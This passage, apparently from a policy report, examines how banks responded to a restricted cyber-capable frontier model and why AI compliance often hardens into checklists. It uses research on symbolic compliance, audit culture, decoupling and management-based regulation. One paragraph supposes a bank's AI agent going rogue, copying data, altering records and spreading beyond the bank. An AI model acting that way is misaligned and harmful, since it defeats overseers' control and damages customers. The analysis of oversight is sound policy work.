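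Access was a bigger problem outside the United States. Bailey said at the end of May that British banks had not yet worked out access to Mythos, though Bowman reported that American banks of all sizes were also worried about getting it. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and its restricted version, Fable 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers, and began restoring access on July 1, after the government lifted the order. A bank that had built its defenses around Mythos 5 would have lost them through no fault of its own or its supplier's. Supervisors outside the United States had little power to prevent this, whatever their technical skill.

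### How prepared British firms were

CMORG's statement that the industry was prepared came two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Bank of England, a CMORG member, soon sounded less confident. In July, its governor told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms should not treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing threat (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*).

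| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 | CMORG | The industry is "prepared" for frontier AI and wider risks |
| May 15 | British Treasury, Bank of England and FCA | Firms that have underinvested in basic security will probably become more exposed |
| July | KPMG (2026) | More than nine in ten banking executives think they could withstand a large AI disruption, but about half have tested this only once and over a quarter never |
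| July 9 | Bailey | The Bank is considering whether the present standard of recovery is adequate |
| November | Bank of England and FCA survey | 88 percent of responding firms expect frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years |

These statements can both be true. A bank can be prepared in the sense of having a plan, staff and backups without knowing whether it could rebuild its payment system in a week. KPMG's figures show that some executives' confidence depends little on testing. The figures may overstate the problem for cyberattacks, since KPMG asked about AI disruption in general and also advises firms on such risks.

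The CMORG statement did not describe any test behind the word "prepared", so the public learned little from it. The group went on to hold a webinar on reducing the risks in May, publish guidance in June, and simulate disruption at a global cloud provider in October. If the published results of the 2027 stress test show how long firms took to restore services, outsiders will have a much better measure of preparedness than anything available in April.

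These responses have not yet been severely tested. At the start of September, widespread attacks using the newly disclosed flaws had not appeared, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. The early warning and the patches may have worked, or attackers may not yet have had comparable models. According to Anand and colleagues, the security company CrowdStrike concluded in October that a hacker in China who attacked South Korean banks had probably used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, together with an AI agent developed in China. If so, attackers can cause trouble without the most restricted model.

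### Whether banks could respond to other frontier risks

Banks moved quickly against Mythos because they had a great deal to lose. They had spent years building security teams, and regulators already required them to hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational failures. They also knew what to do. Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to patch faster, check suppliers, restrict access and improve detection, and noted that none of these measures was new. An industry with small security teams might have responded much more slowly to the same warning, but the episode provides no such comparison. It also can't show how much the banks' compliance programs contributed, because the banks would have defended their money anyway.

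Most of these advantages would disappear if the next restricted model could help someone make a biological weapon. A bank has no biologists to assign to the problem, no flaw of its own to repair and no special reason to pay for a solution. The fast mobilization of hundreds of security staff is therefore poor evidence that enterprises could respond to biological risk.

Loss of control of an AI system falls somewhere in between. If an agent inside a bank started copying data or changing records, security and resilience staff could cut off its credentials and restore the systems from clean backups, as they would after a human attack. Practice at rebuilding from bare metal helps whatever the cause of failure, but rebuilding repairs only the bank's own systems and cannot stop an agent that has already spread elsewhere.

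Banks had time to make repairs because Anthropic, the first developer to reach this level of ability, chose to restrict access to Mythos and warn the government. Bailey expects the same abilities to spread through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which have much weaker safeguards. If a developer released such a model without warning, banks would have no time to make repairs first, and nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

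That is probably why financial supervisors have begun to ask for controls on developers as well as banks. In his August letter, Bailey called on governments to support safe and responsible release of frontier models, and The Record reports that he described closing gaps in national safeguards as a global priority. In late September he called for rigorous testing of frontier models (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). Tests before release could cover biological weapons as well as hacking, so this pressure might reduce risks that no bank would address for its own sake. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial authorities and has no power over AI developers, so Bailey has to persuade governments that do.

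## How compliance turns into checklists, and when it does not

If governments require tests of frontier models, as Bailey wants, companies will have to turn that requirement into procedures, and staff can follow a procedure for years without reducing any risk. Researchers have studied how this happens in employment law, auditing and corporate ethics. Other researchers, mostly working on pollution and food safety, have found that some rules about internal management reduced harm.

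### From a duty to a form

A compliance checklist usually starts with a vague duty. Suppose a regulator expects "appropriate human oversight" of the AI agent that pays a bank's suppliers. Nobody can measure appropriateness, so the compliance team picks something it can count, such as the share of payments that a clerk approved. A consultant turns this into a template for other banks, and a software company adds an approval field to its governance product. An auditor then checks a sample of payments and finds a recorded approval for each one, but nobody has counted how many wrong payments the clerks caught.

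Each step is sensible by itself. A manager can use the count to see when clerks skip approvals, and the template saves a small bank a lawyer's fee. But switching to a better measure soon takes a lot of work. If a bank with 365 models needed 20 hours to redo the records for each, it would spend 7,300 hours, or about four people's work for a year. It would also have to explain to its auditor why this year's figures don't match last year's.

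In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 online tools for checking an AI system against the EU's AI Act and studied 12 of them. They entered descriptions of six invented systems, including a recruitment tool and a spam filter, into the eight tools that use questionnaires, and collected 48 reports. Many reports gave a risk label without establishing whether the company was the system's provider or only its user, although the Act gives the two different duties. The recommendations often restated the law instead of naming a person, a document or a next step.

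The tools covered risk classification fairly consistently but did worse on data governance, robustness and cybersecurity. Users can easily state a system's purpose in a questionnaire, but "is it robust?" has no useful yes-or-no answer, so the duties that need the most engineering are the most likely to be left out. Tao and colleagues warn of "a false sense of compliance". They did not follow any users, so they can't show how often it occurs, but one of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

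### How employers' procedures became evidence of compliance

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman traced a similar process in American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure what they had to do to comply. They responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as protection against lawsuits. Edelman called these structures symbolic because an employer could have them all and still discriminate.

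According to *Working Law*, judges first mentioned the structures in their opinions, then treated them as relevant to whether an employer had broken the law, and finally took their mere presence as evidence of compliance. Edelman and colleagues read roughly a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to the structures more over time. Companies subject to a law therefore help decide what counts as obeying it. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can often defend itself against a harassment claim by showing that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. Employees who expect retaliation, however, have good reason to avoid such a procedure.

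AI law already leaves room for compliance to become a checklist. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. The defense usefully rewards companies that look for their own faults. But NIST sets no maximum error rate, so a court may accept a complete set of documents as substantial compliance.

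Edelman's evidence is strong on how judges reasoned, but it doesn't prove that every structure was useless. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a response to the book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. A 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev and two colleagues, which followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002, offers part of an answer. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did least to raise the share of women and Black employees in management. Making a committee or a dedicated member of staff responsible for the result brought the broadest gains. Some of the measures that employers adopted under the same law therefore worked much better than others.

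### What auditors look at

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described the auditor's role. British governments had come to rely on auditors to check hospitals, universities and companies. Auditors could not watch all that work, so they checked each organization's own system of control, and organizations learned to make themselves easy to audit. Power expected one of two bad results. An organization might keep the audit separate from its real work, or the audit's measures might come to direct the work. In the invoice example, the second would happen if clerks rushed to approve everything because managers watched the approval rate.

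Power built the argument from cases in British public services and company auditing and did not measure how common either result was. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) returned to criticisms of the thesis, including that it lacked a mechanism to explain how the effects persist and change. His answer is that people who must leave an audit trail gradually organize their work around it.

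An AI agent's logs might avoid part of this problem, because software writes them while the agent works and nobody has to fill in a form. But the bank still chooses which events to log. If it records approvals but not how long each reviewer took, an auditor can't tell careful review from automatic clicking.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a gap between an organization's formal policy and its daily practice, as when a bank requires monitoring of its agents but never does it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that there is a second kind, in which staff follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a bank's clerks might faithfully approve every payment but catch few errors.

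An honest auditor with access to the records can find compliance procedures that staff don't carry out. Procedures that staff carry out but that don't work can pass every audit, and stricter enforcement makes this problem worse because staff then spend even more time on them. The British survey of financial firms is a sign of the first problem, since 94 percent had an AI policy and only around half reported ongoing monitoring. It doesn't show how common the second problem is.

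Decoupling is not always deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Managers sometimes faked compliance when outsiders could not see what the company did. Others drifted into decoupling because they disagreed among themselves while outsiders wanted conflicting things.

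Banks face conflicting demands over AI. Stanley contrasts the 2011 model guidance, written to reduce the risk of using bad models, with the 2026 version, which also recognizes the risk of not using models. A bank that must adopt defensive AI quickly and also validate it thoroughly may do neither well, even if no one intends to deceive. Better outside evidence would make compliance harder to fake, but a bank that falls short because its demands conflict needs someone to decide which comes first.

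### What the lock-in model assumes

Burnat and Davidson model the deliberate kind of decoupling. The regulator in their game needs evidence before it can punish a vendor, and the chance of getting it depends on the vendor's openness to inspection and the customer's monitoring:

chance of evidence = 1 − exp(−(α × openness + β × monitoring)).

The constants α and β measure how well openness and monitoring produce evidence. Because of the exponential, each extra unit adds less than the last. The vendor spends on prevention until the cost of a little more equals the penalties it would avoid.

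In the worked example, harm has a probability of 0.6 minus the vendor's prevention. If the customer is so locked in that it doesn't monitor at all, the vendor's choice simplifies to

prevention = 1 − exp(−openness) + strength of independent audits,

up to a maximum of 0.6. With openness at the required minimum of 0.2 and no audits, prevention is 0.18 and harm has a probability of 0.42.

Lock-in matters less to this result than the paper's title suggests. If switching costs nothing, the same equations give a probability of harm of about 0.21, still well above the example's social optimum of zero. Burnat and Davidson therefore call lock-in an amplifier. The result depends much more on the assumption that the regulator needs evidence and the vendor controls much of it.

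In the model, the vendor provides only the minimum required openness because the customer pays nothing extra for more, so a stricter minimum helps. If the minimum were about 0.92 on the scale from 0 to 1, the vendor would prevent all the harm even when the customer was completely locked in.

This remedy works only if openness produces real evidence. If the vendor can meet the requirement with documents that reveal nothing (α = 0), the probability of harm rises from 0.37 to about 0.51 when the switching cost is 9 and there are no audits. The quality of the evidence a checklist requires matters at least as much as how locked in the customer is.

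The model doesn't support the strongest version of the contrary thesis, that compliance programs make oversight worse, because in the model a requirement that yields some evidence always reduces harm somewhat. But the model leaves out the damage that critics worry about most, such as a board that relaxes after receiving a certificate, or the loss of scarce specialists to routine paperwork. It has one vendor, one period and no attackers, and it doesn't include the vendor's reputation over time. Burnat and Davidson add that audits can become a ritual, in which case they contribute little.

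A bank that keeps outdated templates because it has paid for them is also locked in, but the equations cover only the cost of leaving a vendor. The best evidence on lock-in to old templates is how slowly frameworks change.

### How fast the rules change

| Rule or standard | History | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance on models | Issued 2011, replaced 2026 | 15 years |
| ISO 9001 (quality) | Editions in 1987, 1994, 2000, 2008 and 2015 | 6 to 8 years between these editions |
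| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | Editions in 2005, 2013 and 2022 | 8 to 9 years between editions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) | Published December 2023 | First regular review due by about the end of 2028 |
| NIST AI framework | Published January 2023, with a generative AI supplement in July 2024 | Formal review planned by 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | In force August 2024, duties first due August 2026 | Most duties now due December 2027 |
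| Claude Opus | Four releases in 185 days in Han's study | About two months between releases |

ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and certified companies have usually had three years to move to a new edition. If ISO began revising its AI standard in 2028 and took three years, a company could still hold a certificate to the 2023 edition in 2034. At the pace in Han's study, there would be about 30 releases of Claude Opus in the five years before the first review.

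Counting releases exaggerates the difficulty. Most of the decisions in Han's tests stayed the same from one release to the next, and a rule such as "repeat the tests after every change" doesn't go out of date when the model changes. The move from systems that answer questions to systems that act was a bigger problem. Few companies used agents when ISO published its AI standard. By 2026, 80 percent of the British financial firms that completed the full survey had deployed them.

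Europe's technical standards for the AI Act are also late. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, and the bodies are now aiming for the end of 2026. Partly for this reason, the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys. The delay leaves time to write standards that deal with agents. But many companies prepared for the earlier date, so some will have bought forms and software before the standards exist, and will have a reason to prefer standards that match what they bought.

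### Several standards for the same agents

Some organizations working on AI agents in 2026 are trying to move faster. *Coalition Chaos* (2026), by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, counts 18 AI security initiatives. Seven work on agents, including MLCommons, NIST and a Chinese state standards program, and most of them show no visible coordination with each other. Zenity thinks NIST's multi-year consensus process is already struggling to keep up. It warns that the groups could settle on incompatible rules before anyone reconciles them, and proposes a small industry body to track who is doing what.

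Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 initiatives, and Anthropic in eight. Leaving them out would be a mistake, because they know more than almost anyone about how agents fail. But Edelman's history is a reason to watch whether their existing practices gradually become the definition of good practice.

The newer agent standards correct some faults of the older ones. AIUC-1's quarterly revisions and the expiring approvals in the MLCommons draft help keep requirements and approvals from going out of date. AIUC-1's agent tests help with the second kind of decoupling, because a test can show that a control doesn't work.

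Having several standards creates a new weakness, though. If a bank accepts any of four certificates, a vendor can choose the easiest, which in the lock-in model becomes the minimum. The bank can avoid this by specifying which test results it wants. Competition between standards may still be useful while nobody knows which tests predict real failures, but only if someone compares test results with later incidents. No such comparison appears to have been published yet.

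Only two or three of the 18 initiatives Zenity counted work on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, which suggests a shortage of standards for the most severe risks. Most of the initiatives would do little for frontier oversight even if the groups coordinated perfectly.

### Rules that require companies to plan

In 2003 Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made the best-known argument that rules about management can build real competence. Under what they call management-based regulation, a regulator requires a factory to study its own risks, write a plan and keep the plan up to date, rather than telling it which equipment to install or how much it may pollute. This leaves the decisions to the factory's managers, who know their processes better than any inspector does. It works best where companies differ too much for one rule and the regulator can't easily measure the harm.

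AI fits that description well. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for fixed rules to be the main approach. They would require companies to list a system's uses and possible failures, test it, monitor it and keep revising the plan, and would let regulators or outside auditors look at the records. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that an outside reviewer of Uber's plan might have asked for more testing at night. A good reviewer might also have asked how Uber knew that its safety drivers were watching the road, since the driver in this case was allegedly watching television on her phone.

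Planning rules have reduced harm elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite a fall in foodborne illness after the US government required juice producers to identify and control the points where contamination could occur. The pollution studies are more detailed, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* presents strong evidence that pollution prevention programs can change toxic releases.

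Supporters of these rules acknowledge their limits. Coglianese and Crum expect companies to "go through the motions" if nobody checks their plans. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that the gains are real but unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on such rules.

The replacement of the bank guidance in April 2026 is also evidence that frameworks can change. Stanley points out that an outdated framework can do damage if a bank can't deploy AI to defend itself because its validation process was designed for models that forecast loan losses. The agencies removed that obstacle for generative AI, but only after 15 years and by excluding the technology from the guidance. The OCC followed with its examiner framework within seven months, which is a better sign. But newer rules would not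 solve everything, since JPMorgan approved its flawed risk model when the 2011 guidance was only nine months old.

### Two attempts to cut toxic releases

Two programs for American factories show the difference between planning that works and planning that doesn't. Since the late 1980s, US plants have had to report their releases of many toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the figures. Researchers can therefore judge both programs by pounds released rather than by the quality of the paperwork.

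The first program was a set of planning laws that 14 states adopted in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. Massachusetts, one of the 14 states, requires a state-certified planner to approve each plan but doesn't require the plant to carry it out.

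The second was Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1988. Members promised to adopt management practices for preventing pollution and running plants safely. A 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving no faster than other chemical companies. At the time, the association had no outside checks and no real penalties for members that did little. It later made outside verification a condition of membership, according to Coglianese and Nash.

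Both programs asked managers to think about pollution, and both operated while the public could see the release figures, so published data alone does not explain why their results differed. The state laws legally required plants to analyze their own production processes, and Massachusetts also required a qualified planner. A plant could sign up to Responsible Care's general practices without doing any of this. The plants under state law may also have had a financial reason to follow their plans, since using less of a chemical saves money on buying and disposing of it.

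These figures are averages over many plants, which report their own releases. The totals count a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a dangerous one. States that passed planning laws may also have differed from the others in ways that affected pollution. The studies don't follow one compliance department as it improves, and there appears to be no good public study of that for AI. Still, the comparison fits the other evidence. The workplaces in Kalev's study did better when a particular person was responsible, and JPMorgan's validators lacked the standing to make the bank drop models they had disapproved.

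A planning rule therefore seems most likely to build competence when the planner understands the process, someone can punish empty work, and the company benefits from reducing harm. A measure of harm that the planner doesn't control lets outsiders check whether the rule works. The invoice agent could meet all these conditions. The bank loses money on wrong payments, a supervisor can plant false invoices to see whether the controls catch them, and staff can watch the agent to learn how it fails.

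A duty on the same bank to plan against a stranger's misuse of the underlying model would meet almost none of these conditions. The compliance team would probably write a short statement, attach the developer's safety report and update the date every year. The duty would make more sense for the developer, which can see how people use its model and change its safeguards. But the developer also bears little of the harm, so outside testers would need to check its plans, and a regulator would need the power to act on what they found.
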